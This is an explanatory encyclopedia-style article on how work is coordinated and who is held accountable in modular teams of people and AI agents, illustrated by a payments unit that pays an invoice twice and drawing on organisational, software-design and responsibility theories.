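# Coordination and accountability in modular teams of humans and machines

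## What a modular team of humans and machines is

A modular team of humans and machines is a group in which people and AI systems each handle a defined part of a shared task and pass their work to one another in agreed formats. It may include several people and several AI systems, some of which may only direct or check other AI systems. Researchers study how the separate pieces of work come to fit together (coordination) and who must answer for the failure when they don't (accountability).

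A payments unit in a mid-sized company might have a manager, a clerk and three AI agents. The reading agent opens the invoices that suppliers send by e-mail and extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the order number. The matching agent finds the purchase order for each invoice and compares the two. The drafting agent prepares a payment for every invoice that matches. The clerk types in the few invoices that still come on paper and sorts out any invoices that the matching agent cannot match. The manager approves each payment before any money leaves the account. This step is an approval gate, a point at which an action waits until a named person approves it. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe a very similar arrangement in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, where an agent can schedule routine invoices for the next payment run but cannot release money until a human manager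 signs off.

Suppose that a supplier e-mails an invoice and, to be safe, also posts a copy. The reading agent processes the e-mail, and the clerk types in the paper copy. The matching agent finds a valid order for each, because it was instructed to check that an order exists and nobody thought to have it check whether an earlier invoice had already used that order. The manager receives one draft on Tuesday and the other on Friday, and both look correct. The company pays twice, although every member of the unit has followed instructions. This raises the questions of how the parts of such a unit can coordinate their work and who is accountable for the second payment.

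### Agents, modules and interfaces

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and taking actions. Wiles and colleagues distinguish agents, which can do things by themselves, from other AI systems, which only return text in a conversation. The matching agent, for instance, might write to a supplier for a missing order number. How much freedom an agent has differs from one action to the next. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research for the US military, suggests asking whom any team member, human or machine, is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. The drafting agent, for example, has wide autonomy to prepare payments but none to send them.

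A module is a part of a team or task that others can use without knowing how it works inside, because they deal with it only through an interface. The interface is the agreed form in which one module passes work, information or requests to another. Between the reading agent and the matching agent, it is a record with four fields. Modules are attractive because the company could replace the reading agent with a newer one, or with a person at a keyboard, and the matching agent would work as before as long as it still received those four fields. But no one further along receives information that the record leaves out, and this record has no field for whether another copy of the invoice is on its way.

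A mixed team is a group of at least one person and at least one machine that depend on each other's work and share a goal. Researchers also call it a human-AI team, a human-agent team or a human-autonomy team. Definitions differ mainly in how much they require of the machine. *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024) requires it to be at least partly autonomous in its decisions, its adaptation or its communication.

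### Teammate or tool

People disagree about whether the three agents are members of the team or part of its equipment. Under the National Academies committee's functional test, an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on a role and can work interdependently with the other members. A soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but none of these has a role of its own that interlocks with the soldier's. The test also excludes some groups of people, such as individuals who each report to a superior officer and each receive separate orders. Search dogs pass, since team members do not have to resemble humans.

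The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling a machine a teammate. He argues that a designer who promises a teammate will probably disappoint or mislead the people who have to work with it, and that terms such as "supertool" or "active appliance" make it clearer that the machine serves human goals under human control. The committee conceded that the systems of 2022 fell well short of what a good teammate does. It kept the word because a list of what good teammates do gives designers something to aim at, and it denied that the word implies equal authority or responsibility.

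Both sides want people in charge, so they disagree mainly about how the word affects those who hear it. Wiles and colleagues propose a mechanism. A manager is likely to treat a draft from a "tool" like the output of a spreadsheet, as their own work that they must verify, whereas a draft from an "employee" and any mistakes in it feel like somebody else's.

The usual definitions also do not let anyone decide which real systems are teams. Hughes and Habli (2026) point out in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* that a phrase such as "acting as team members" depends on how someone perceives the machine, and that nobody has said how to measure that perception reliably. Schmutz and colleagues suspect that many of the "AI teammates" in published experiments are better seen as tools. The functional test at least gives an answer for the payments unit. The drafting agent passes, whatever the company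 calls it, because it has a role, cannot start until the matching agent has finished, and settles small matters alone.

### Pairings and layouts

Work inside such a unit passes between people, between people and machines, and between machines. The manager and the clerk can ask each other what a strange entry means, and each has a rough idea of what the other needs to know. Psychologists call this common understanding a shared mental model.

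The clerk and the matching agent may have no such understanding even if they exchange messages without trouble. The National Academies committee describes a study in which crews of two people and a computer program controlled remotely piloted aircraft. The program could communicate in a restricted form of English, but it did not anticipate what the people would need, so they had to ask, which delayed the work on each target. The people then began to work the way the program did, and coordination broke down across the whole crew, including between the humans.

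There is no human between the reading agent and the matching agent, and no one has to look at what they exchange. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how agents hand tasks to one another, adds that this could become more complicated in the future, because agents may act for different owners or as delegates of other agents, with aims unknown to the agents they deal with.

The simplest layout is one person with one assistant, such as a clerk who asks a chatbot to check a supplier's arithmetic. Most of the experiments that Hughes and Habli reviewed used this layout, so most of the experimental evidence comes from teams with a single join.

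In another arrangement, one person supervises several agents, as the payments manager does. Engineers call this supervisory control. The person sets the goals, watches whether operations are normal, and steps in when they are not. The person's attention limits how many agents they can supervise. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation*, designers have to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

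A company that wants more agents than its manager can watch may add an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents and assembles their results. The manager then sees one summary instead of three streams of work. Large organisations go further and connect several units through interfaces, quite possibly with nobody managing the whole. For example, a purchasing unit issues orders, the supplier's billing agent sends invoices, and the payments unit pays against the orders.

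Diagrams of these layouts tend to blur the difference between who talks to whom and who leads. Hughes and Habli separate the two, using categories from the psychology of human teams. Messages can run through a central member, up and down a hierarchy, or freely among everyone. One member can lead, the role can rotate, several members can lead at once, or a manager outside the team can lead. The member at the centre of the messages is often the leader but need not be. For example, an orchestrator is at the centre, but the manager above it remains the formal leader and knows mostly what the orchestrator passes up. Wiles and colleagues use a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to approve, and real authority, which is the effective control that comes from initiative and information. An orchestrator can leave a manager with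 all of the formal authority but little real authority.

### Four kinds of interdependence

Coordination means managing the dependencies between activities, so how much of it a unit needs depends on how its members rely on each other's work. The sociologist James Thompson distinguished three patterns of dependence in 1967, and later team researchers added a fourth. *Complex Problem Solving in Teams* (Hagemann and Kluge, 2017) defines all four.

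Interdependence is pooled when members work separately and their results are added together. The clerk types in paper invoices while the reading agent takes in e-mailed ones, and neither needs anything from the other.

Work is sequential when it flows in one direction. The matching agent cannot start on an invoice until the reading agent has finished with it, and the drafting agent has to wait for both.

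Interdependence is reciprocal when work goes back and forth. For example, the matching agent flags an invoice that is higher than its order, and the clerk gets a corrected one from the supplier. The agent then runs the comparison again and finds that the quantity is now wrong. This continues until the invoice matches the order.

Interdependence is intensive when all members must diagnose and solve a problem together, at the same time. Suppose the bank rejects a whole payment run an hour before the deadline. The manager, the clerk and the agents then have to work on the fault together, each adjusting to what the others find. This kind is also called "team" interdependence, for example in *Complex Interdependence in Task-Performing Groups* (Saavedra, Earley and Van Dyne, 1993), which reports a laboratory experiment that included all four kinds, with 118 three-person groups.

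Researchers usually rank the four by how much coordination each requires. The double payment shows why this ranking shouldn't be taken too literally, since it began at the lowest level, between two members who never interact and whom nobody had thought to coordinate. *Coordination*, an overview of the organisational research, lists a lack of duplicated work as one of the marks of well-aligned work, and by that measure the unit had failed before anyone assigned blame.

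The ladder has drawn criticism for another reason, which is that it ranks without measuring. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, repeat a question that earlier critics had put to Thompson: are three pooled dependencies more or less than one reciprocal dependency? Their own proposal is an index that runs from 0, complete independence, to 1, complete dependence:

dependence = (F² + B²) / (R² + F² + B²)

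F is the part of a unit's outcome that the other unit's action alone determines, B is the part that depends on how the two units' actions combine, and R is the part that the unit's own action alone determines. In their example, a sales manager is rewarded for sales volume and gains only if a credit manager approves a new customer's order. The sales manager can't affect that reward alone, so the sales manager's index is 1. The credit manager mostly cares about avoiding bad debts and can do that alone, so the credit manager's index is well below a half. Dependence can therefore be lopsided, which a label such as "reciprocal" conceals. It is probably lopsided in the payments unit, where the manager's results depend on the agents' work.

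*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022), a study of people and a simulated robot on rescue tasks, also distinguishes between hard and soft dependence. Dependence is hard when a member lacks the capacity to do the job alone, like a search drone that cannot carry a victim. It is soft when members could manage separately but do better together. The clerk's dependence on the matching agent is soft as long as the clerk still remembers how to match invoices by hand.

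### Responsibility, accountability and liability

When someone discovers the second payment, people will ask who is responsible, a word that has several everyday meanings. In the narrow sense, responsibility is the duty to do something, or the fault for having done it badly. Accountability is the obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for a harm or bear a penalty.

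In the payments unit, fault, accountability and liability may each fall on a different party. The fault may lie with whoever wrote the matching agent's instructions, perhaps an engineer who has since left. The manager, who approved both payments, has to account for them to the finance director. The supplier is normally liable for repaying the surplus, but if it has gone bankrupt, the company bears the loss unless its contract with the software vendor shifts some of it.

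A company can assign duties to an agent, but accountability is much harder to assign, because an agent may produce an explanation on request but has no pay, job or reputation to lose. Wiles and colleagues call the result an accountability wedge, a gap between the party people see as responsible and the party they can actually hold responsible. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports that one organisation named its agent Kevin, and that "Kevin made a mistake" is the standard response to an error there.

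The National Academies committee holds that people remain legally and morally answerable and should be in charge of the team. That rules out Kevin, but it does not specify which person, and many organisations have not specified this either. *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026) describes a Conference Board survey of 775 leaders, 37% of whom said ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear. The question was about decisions at the top, and responsibility may be clearer or less clear at lower levels.

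### Origins

The study of mixed teams grew out of human-factors research, which examines how people work with machines. "Supervisory control", one of its central terms, originally applied only to people. In 1934 Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson used it to describe how workers in a production team divided their tasks. In the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues applied the term to people who oversee automated systems, and described levels of automation. By 1995 researchers were discussing AI as a teammate for human operators, and around the same time Cristiano Castelfranchi and Katia Sycara were working on trust and delegation between people and software agents. Schmutz and colleagues complain that current researchers neglect this work and keep rediscovering its results.

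The "machine as teammate" became a research programme with *Machines as teammates*, by Seeber, Bittner and colleagues. In early 2018 they asked collaboration researchers to imagine a hurricane response in which an AI weather expert named Kate argues over where to send a repair robot, and to list the questions that science would have to answer first. Sixty-five researchers sent in 819 questions. Seeber and colleagues thought that a real machine teammate would have to be more capable than the chatbots of the time. From 2023 developers connected large language models, systems that learn from text to produce text, to software tools and let them work through tasks step by step. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies from 2007 to 2024, credits language models with speeding up both the development of agents and the research on teams that include them.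 Some organisations now give agents formal roles. In the survey that Wiles and colleagues reported in 2026, 23% of managers said that their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

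## Theories of how work is divided into modules and joined again

A company that puts AI agents on its organisational chart has to decide where one member's work ends and the next's begins. Most of the theory on this question is decades old and deals with firms, products and computer programs. Much of it makes no assumption about whether the parts are people or machines.

### Nearly separate parts

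In *The architecture of complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon described two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose customers keep phoning. Each of their watches has 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles a watch in one go, so it falls apart whenever he puts it down to take a call. Hora first makes sub-assemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a bigger one, and then joins ten of the bigger ones into a watch. He completes 111 assemblies for each watch (100 + 10 + 1), but a call destroys only the one he is working on. Suppose the phone has a one-in-a-hundred chance of ringing each time either of them adds a part. Tempus then completes about 43 of every million watches he starts, and takes about 2.3 million steps for each one he finishes, while Hora takes fewer than 1,200.

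Simon also imagined a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who can only test whole combinations faces 100¹⁰ possibilities. If the lock is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. Modules help a team in the same way if somebody can check each module's output separately. The payments company can compare the reading agent's record with the invoice, without waiting for a payment to go wrong.

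*Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (Simon, 2002) defines a nearly decomposable system as one in which the rates of interaction within components are much higher than the rates between them. The links between components are weak but not negligible. In the short run each component behaves almost independently, and in the long run the others affect it only in aggregate. For example, a payments unit can ignore the purchasing unit on a given morning, but over a year its workload depends on how many orders the purchasing unit places, and hardly at all on who placed each one.

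The philosopher Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, thought this a little optimistic because the connections that cut across components are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. The double payment supports his view. A supplier might send both an e-mail and a paper copy only once in a thousand invoices, so the link between the reading agent and the clerk is extremely weak by Simon's measure, yet it cost the company the full price of an invoice. The frequency with which two modules interact is therefore a poor guide to whether a designer can ignore the link between them.

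### What a module should hide

In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas proposed that programmers list the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and give each one to a module that hides it from the others. He called this information hiding. Programmers at the time usually drew a flowchart of the processing and turned each step into a module. Parnas compared the two approaches on a small program that makes an alphabetical index. In the flowchart design, nearly every module worked directly on the stored text, so changing how the program stored text meant changes almost everywhere. In the other design, a single module handled storage and the rest got lines of text through it, so the same change affected only that module.

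The payments unit is divided according to the steps in the flowchart: read, match, draft and approve. This division still hides one changeable decision well, since only the reading agent depends on how each supplier lays out its invoices. But no module decides when two documents are the same invoice. Parnas's rule would give that decision its own module, such as a register that every invoice must pass through, whether it came by e-mail or post.

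Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, who studied the computer industry, name three purposes of modularity in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (2006): to keep complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel and to leave room for an uncertain future. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* they distinguish hidden modules, whose designers can change them freely, from visible ones, which contain design rules that everybody else must obey for the parts to work together. In the payments unit, the four-field record is a design rule, and the reading agent's way of deciphering a smudged scan belongs to a hidden module.

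Because a company can replace a hidden module without changing the rest, Baldwin and Clark treat each one as an option in the financial sense, a right to make a change without a duty to do so. Several separate options can be worth more than one option on the whole package. Suppose that new versions of the reading agent and the matching agent are each equally likely to save the unit ten hours of work a month or add ten, and that the company can test them before deciding whether to adopt them. If the two come only as a package, the company saves 20 hours with a probability of one quarter and otherwise saves nothing, for an average of five hours a month. If it can adopt either one alone, each saves an average of five hours, for a total of ten.

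Design rules are hard to change because every module relies on them. A fifth field for the supplier's own invoice number would have exposed the duplicate, but to add it, the company would have to change the reading agent, the matching agent and the form the clerk fills in.

### Sixty-six links or twenty-one

Modules also reduce the amount of communication. A team of n members who all talk to one another has n(n − 1)/2 links, so twelve members have 66. If they are divided into three modules of four and only the module leads talk across modules, the number falls to 21, with six links inside each module and three among the leads. The reduction grows with team size. Dividing 24 members into six such modules cuts the number of links from 276 to 51.

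The other 45 pairs in the team of twelve can now communicate only through leads. In 18 of these pairs, messages pass through one lead, and in the other 27 they pass through two. If each lead recognises an important detail and passes it on nine times out of ten, a detail that must go through two leads arrives 81% of the time. The arrangement also depends on its designer having known which 45 pairs did not need to talk directly.

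The main weakness of modularity is therefore that an interface covers only the dependencies its designer thought of. The Innovation Show, a business podcast, retells Clark's example of the Chevrolet Vega, a small car that shook itself apart on the test track. The manufacturer had learned over decades how to fit the parts of big cars together, but much of that knowledge was unwritten and did not apply to a small one. Baldwin argues on the same podcast that AI agents are modules too, and that companies must first map what each task passes to which others, which most have never done. Such a map would be useful, but it might not have prevented the double payment, because nothing passes between the clerk and the reading agent and the map would show no link between them.

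A company can also divide work too finely. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) simulated organisations trying to improve a complex system. Too much integration slowed adaptation and could lock an organisation into an inferior design early on. Too much modularity could prevent improvement altogether, because modules that were really parts of one problem kept changing in response to one another. In the payments unit, one engineer might make the reading agent shorten suppliers' names because the matching agent rejects long ones, while another engineer makes the matching agent expect long names because it has been receiving them. Each repair would undo the other. The simulation included no people or AI agents, so it shows that such cycles are possible but not how common they are.

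### The dependencies in a payments unit

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities, a definition intended to fit people and computers equally well. A designer can use it by listing the dependencies and choosing a way to manage each. The table applies the paper's main types of dependency to the payments unit.

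| Dependency | In the payments unit | Ways to manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Every draft needs the manager's time and money from the same account | First come, first served; priority by due date; a budget |
| Prerequisite | Drafting cannot start until matching has finished | Notification, sequencing, tracking of late items |
| Transfer | Records have to get from the reading agent to the matching agent | Delivery just in time, or a queue between the two |
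| Usability | The matching agent must be able to use the record it receives | A standard format, or a format designed together with its users |
| Simultaneity | Two processes must not update the same order at once | Scheduling, synchronisation |
| Task and subtask | Reading, matching, drafting and approving must add up to paying suppliers correctly | Choosing the goal, dividing it into tasks |

The unit handles prerequisites, transfers and usability well, but it mishandles a shared resource, the purchase order. Each order can cover only one invoice, and nothing marked this order as used after Tuesday's payment. The obvious remedy is to mark each order when an invoice uses it and have the matching agent check for the mark.

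That remedy works if the copies arrive three days apart, but it could fail if they arrive in the same minute. The matching agent might process both at once, find the order unmarked each time, and mark it twice. Malone and Crowston describe the same fault in updating a bank balance, where two processes read the balance, each adds a deposit, and one overwrites the other's result. Programmers prevent this with mutual exclusion, which here means combining the check and the mark into one operation that only one process can run at a time.

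The deeper mistake was in how the company divided its goal of paying each debt once. It split the work into reading, matching, drafting and approving, but none of these tasks included making sure that a debt was paid only once.

Malone and Corwston also discuss how to assign tasks. In a central scheme, a single decision maker assigns all the work, much as an orchestrator does. In a market scheme, a client announces a task, members who are able and free to do it send in bids, and the client chooses one. Malone and Smith used mathematical models to show that central schemes need less communication than decentralised markets but are more vulnerable when a processor fails. An orchestrator thus reduces the communication needed to coordinate agents, but the whole unit may stop if the orchestrator fails.

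Malone and Crowston hesitated to call any of this a theory, and described their field as "a collection of intriguing analogies, scattered results, and partial frameworks". Their list of dependencies works as a checklist, but it doesn't estimate how much harm a missed dependency will do, and they expected people to find many more kinds. The list suits mixed teams because hardly anything in it depends on who does the work. The order needs its mark whether a clerk or an agent does the matching. Motivation is the main exception, as they noted, because a programmer controls it in a software module but nobody fully controls it in a colleague.

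### Knowing what the others know

With an interface, team members do not need to know how the others work. People who work together usually know a lot about each other anyway, and this can help when something happens that the interface does not cover.

Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse developed the theory of shared mental models in the early 1990s to explain how expert crews can coordinate with little talking. Members who have similar ideas of the equipment, the task, and each other's roles and habits can predict what a colleague will need. Their knowledge does not have to be identical, and in a modular team identical knowledge would defeat the purpose of dividing the work, since everyone would have to learn everything. But members do need compatible ideas of what happens where their modules join.

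Transactive memory is knowledge of who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed the idea in the 1980s, at first to describe couples, who can remember more together than either could alone because each knows what the other keeps track of. Members of a group learn who is expert in what, pass new information to the relevant expert, and ask that expert when they need it. Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote tested this in the 1990s by having small groups assemble radios. Groups that had trained together made fewer errors than groups whose members had trained separately, apparently because they had learned who was good at which part of the job.

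In the payments unit, the clerk may well know that this supplier always posts a copy. A human colleague doing the matching might have learned that in conversation, or at least have known whom to ask. The matching agent could ask only if somebody had recorded that the clerk knows about suppliers' habits and had given the agent a way to contact the clerk. An agent that starts each job afresh does not learn whom to consult by working alongside people, unless its developers save a record of each job and supply it for the next. But the developers can give the agent a complete directory on its first day, which few new clerks receive. Both theories therefore describe what an agent needs, but the way people acquire it may be a poor guide for agents.

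### Observable, predictable, directable

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) tried to turn ideas about teamwork into requirements that engineers can implement. Robot designers usually divided a job into tasks and allocated each to a person or a machine. Johnson and colleagues objected that this hides coordination problems without solving them, because what one member does often has to change with what the other is doing.

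They define interdependence as the relationships members use to manage hard and soft dependencies in a joint activity. Soft dependencies are those where help is useful but not essential. In their experience, good teams often differ from great ones in how they handle soft dependencies, for example in whether members mention that they are running late.

Every relationship can also create new dependencies. In their example, a guide dog makes up for a blind person's lack of sight, but the person now needs a way to control where the dog goes. Similarly, if a manager who cannot watch three agents adds an orchestrator, someone then has to check the orchestrator.

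To support such relationships, an interface must provide observability, predictability and directability. Observability means that a member shows the relevant parts of its status and knowledge in a form others can interpret. The matching agent would be more observable if it showed the manager that an order already had an invoice attached. Predictability means that a member acts regularly enough for others to rely on it when they plan. If the matching agent sometimes stops at a missing order number and sometimes guesses, the clerk has to check everything. Directability means that members can influence what the others do, for example when the manager tells the agents to hold all invoices from one supplier. This applies to machines as well as people, so the matching agent should also be able to ask the clerk to phone that supplier.

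Johnson and colleagues cite a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen in which scientists sent commands to a robot in a desert. The scientists had trouble diagnosing problems because they could not see the robot carry out the commands. They also did not understand why it made certain decisions, and in some situations they had no authority over it.

Observability is compatible with information hiding because the two principles concern different things. Parnas wanted to hide how a module does its work so that nobody else comes to depend on the method, while Johnson and colleagues want others to see what state the work is in. The matching agent can hide its comparison method and still report that it has matched an order twice. Johnson and colleagues also warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and recommend only as much of each property as the relationship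 needs.

Their practical evidence is that their institute's team won the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, had 26 teams from eight countries control a simulated disaster-response robot. The teams differed in far more than their design method, so it is hard to tell from the win how much the method contributed. The method is also laborious, because designers must write down for every task who could perform it, who could support them, and how reliably. This is feasible for a robot and its operators, but for a unit of twelve it may be feasible only if modules first reduce the number of links, which the competition did not test.

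### How large a team should be

These theories do not determine the size at which the coordination another member requires outweighs their contribution. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, calculate such a size for firms that employ people, AI agents or both. Their model separates competence (skill at the work itself) from coordination (the ability to work well with others).

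In their simplest example, every worker has a coding skill, a writing skill and a coordination score. The firm's competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its average coding skill and its average writing skill, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low. A firm with m members, whose average coordination is y\*, then has

output per member = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y\*) × 1/(1+m)

The exponential term is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The constant φ sets the size of that gain. The next term is what members gain by building on their colleagues' work, and the last is the attention they lose to dealing with more colleagues.

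Competence multiplies output by the same amount at every size, so it raises the whole curve without moving its peak. For the other terms, it is easiest to look at the proportional change in output per member as the firm grows. Division of labour adds φ/(1+m)², while the net loss from divided attention is (1−y\*)/(1+m). A firm should grow until the two are equal, which gives the best size:

m\* = φ/(1 − y\*) − 1

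Imas and colleagues set φ at 7/4. A coordination score of 0.75 then gives a best size of 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6, a score of 0.9 gives 16.5 (the model allows fractions of a member), and a score of 0.99 gives 174. If the score reaches 1, the loss disappears and output per member keeps rising towards a ceiling. Above 1, there is no ceiling, because each newcomer adds more to the others' work than they take away in attention. A larger firm always produces more per member, so there is no best size. Imas and colleagues call agents above this threshold supercooperative.

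The example also shows why solo tests can mislead an employer. A coder has a coding skill of 9 and a writing skill of 1, a writer has the reverse, and each has a competence of only 1.8 alone. A team of six coders produces 5.0 units per person, while a team of three coders and three writers produces 13.8 per person because its average skills are 5 and 5. A coordinator who scores 1 on both skills but 0.97 on coordination would produce about 2.3 units alone, less than anyone else. Adding this person to the mixed team raises its total output from about 83 to 91.

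A mixed firm's coordination score is the average of its members' scores. If people score 0.75 and agents 0.9, a firm that is half of each scores 0.825 and has a best size of 9. When agents are the better coordinators, as here, improving their coordination enlarges the firm in two ways. It raises the average directly, and it shifts the firm towards agents, because larger firms benefit more from good coordinators. When people are the better coordinators, the outcome is less clear, because better agents may displace some of them, which makes the firm grow less than it otherwise would.

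Mixed firms do best when people and agents coordinate equally well and have complementary skills. If their skills are the same and people coordinate better, people and agents end up in separate firms, because adding agents would weaken the coordination that allows a human firm to be large. As agents improve, they replace people gradually in mixed firms, but human-only firms can disappear all at once, as they do in one of the examples when the agents' coordination passes about 0.85.

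These results follow from the assumptions, and Imas and colleagues stress that they are "not empirical forecasts". They call the formula for output somewhat ad hoc, and say that regulation, competition and limited capacity, among other things, would probably prevent one firm from growing without limit. They place current agents below the threshold of 1 because of measured failures in agent teams, but a company cannot get the score directly from a test.

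The model is also difficult to apply to modular teams because it contains no modules. It treats coordination as a single average, so a good coordinator is equally useful anywhere in the firm. Yet someone who noticed duplicates would have prevented the second payment if they had seen both the paper and the e-mailed invoices in the payments unit, but could have done nothing from the purchasing department. A firm's best size is also not the best size for a team, since a firm of 60 might consist of ten units of six.

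### Do human principles carry over to agents?

In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) argue that designers of agent teams can learn from human organisations but cannot simply copy their structure. They count a principle as constructive if it yields higher average performance on a set of tasks than a baseline principle does. The test is sensible, but they do not run it, so their recommendations remain hypotheses.

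Whether a principle carries over from human organisations to AI agents should depend on why people needed it. Imas and colleagues give three reasons why human organisations become less efficient as they grow. People have limited attention and memory, much of their knowledge is hard to put into words and gets lost when they pass work on, and they have their own careers to consider. Copies of an agent need not have these problems to the same degree. They share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and one copy can give another its full working state, including every file, intermediate result and message.

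Specialisation is one principle that changes when the team members are AI agents. A hospital needs cardiologists because no doctor can learn all of medicine. Xian and colleagues describe some medical agent systems that divide work by profession, as a hospital does, and others that assign each agent a step in the workflow. If the "cardiologist" and the "radiologist" are copies of one model with different instructions, dividing the work between them adds no knowledge to what the model already has. The division may still be worthwhile, because agents can work in parallel and designers can limit what each may do. Xian and colleagues consider systems divided by step easier to debug and to keep within the rules. They add that agents do not reliably keep to their roles over a long exchange, a problem that standard theories of organisation do not address.

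Handoffs between copies should become easier, since the sender does not have to summarise. But an agent that receives everything may overlook the part that matters, and Xian and colleagues note that agents become less sensitive to context as tasks get longer. A module with access to all of another's working state may also come to rely on details that the other's designer meant to change, which is what Parnas wanted to prevent. Agents from different providers do not share weights in any case. A person cannot absorb an agent's full working state, so the payments manager still gets a summary.

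Agents can also share a long-term memory, which according to Xian and colleagues has no exact equivalent in human organisations. In principle this makes transactive memory less important, because an agent that can look something up does not need to know who knows it. But the memory is a shared resource, so two agents that update it at once can overwrite each other's entries, as in Malone and Crowston's bank account example.

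Having a second person check the work is a practice that works less well when the checkers are copies of the same AI agent. If two independent checkers each miss one error in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. Two copies with the same blind spots may miss the same errors, in which case the second check adds nothing. Debate between agents has a similar weakness. Xian and colleagues compare it to conflict in human groups, which helps up to a point, and report that too much debate can lower performance and create an echo chamber.

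They are more hopeful about the habits of high-reliability organisations, which work in dangerous conditions and rarely have accidents. They translate one habit, a preoccupation with failure, into giving coding agents the highest reward only when the entire program runs. Another, a reluctance to simplify, becomes a rule that an agent must execute a change before committing to it. Neither rule relies on human psychology, so both could plausibly work for machines. But the rules require more capable agents, because every agent has to look for faults.

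Xian and colleagues also consider who accounts for a failure when an agent uses tools on a user's behalf. If a single agent selects and operates all the tools, it accounts for every action. If software providers supply their own agents, each provider is responsible for the tools it bundles, and the user's agent accounts for its choice of provider. If a team of specialised agents handles the tools, an investigator can assess each agent on its stage of the work. These divisions help to locate a fault, especially when modules have clear interfaces, but they do not settle which person must answer for it.

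## Theories of who is responsible when many contribute

Investigators may find the exact stage where a payment went wrong and still not know whom to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

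When many people contribute to an outcome, the usual response is to blame either whoever is at the top or the group as a whole. Thompson thought that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed judging each person by whether they helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely. Officials may contest the first criterion by saying that the same thing would have happened without them, and the second by saying that they did not know or had no choice.

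### The double payment, member by member

Everyone involved in the double payment meets the causal criterion, from the supplier who sent two copies to the manager who approved both drafts. If any of them had skipped their step for one copy, the company would have paid only once.

Almost no one meets the second criterion. The supplier posted a copy to be safe and could expect a customer to notice. The clerk could not see what had arrived by e-mail. The agents followed their instructions, and the engineer who wrote them had included the check the company asked for. The manager saw two drafts, three days apart, and both looked correct.

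A review of Thompson's later book *Restoring Responsibility* explains how Thompson assesses people with such excuses. Low-level officials answer for what an average person in their position could have achieved, while the designers of the institution bear the major share of responsibility. An average clerk might have mentioned that this supplier always sends two copies, but had no one to tell. An average manager could have searched the recent payments for the same amount. If each search takes a minute, this is reasonable for ten drafts a day, but 300 would take five hours. Most of the blame therefore goes to whoever divided the work without assigning anyone to look for duplicates.

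The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two "many hands" problems. In a responsibility void, several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The double payment looks more like fragmentation, because the designer is responsible for the missing check and the manager perhaps for approving too quickly, but neither is responsible for the whole loss.

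*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that whoever accepts a result from upstream is responsible for accepting it, which would make the trace much shorter. Under this rule, an agent that uses a faulty result should have rejected it, and the agent stands in for its designer. The end user has the final responsibility for using the chain at all. The rule always identifies someone responsible, but if the company treats the manager as the end user, it identifies the person furthest from the error, who in this case had no information that would have revealed it.

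In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the warning to machine learning. Many hands is one of her four barriers to accountability. The others are that developers dismiss bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies own software without being liable for it. The payments unit could face all four. The vendor might call the missing check a bug, the staff might say the agent made a mistake, and the contract might exclude the vendor's liability.

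*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined terms of service and found that they treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of its user's intent, however much the agent did alone. The paper suggests recording separately who initiated an action, who approved the plan, who executed it and who put the result into use. Without such a record, each side can blame the other. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) describe this problem with weapons, where manufacturers usually say that the user is responsible and commanders may reply that the system malfunctioned.

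### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) considers machines whose behaviour nobody can predict. But everyone in the payments unit could have known what the matching agent would do, because it followed its instructions exactly.

The operator of a machine is ordinarily responsible if it works as its manual says, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. The rule is fair because the manual gives the operator control by stating what the machine will do. Matthias argued that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

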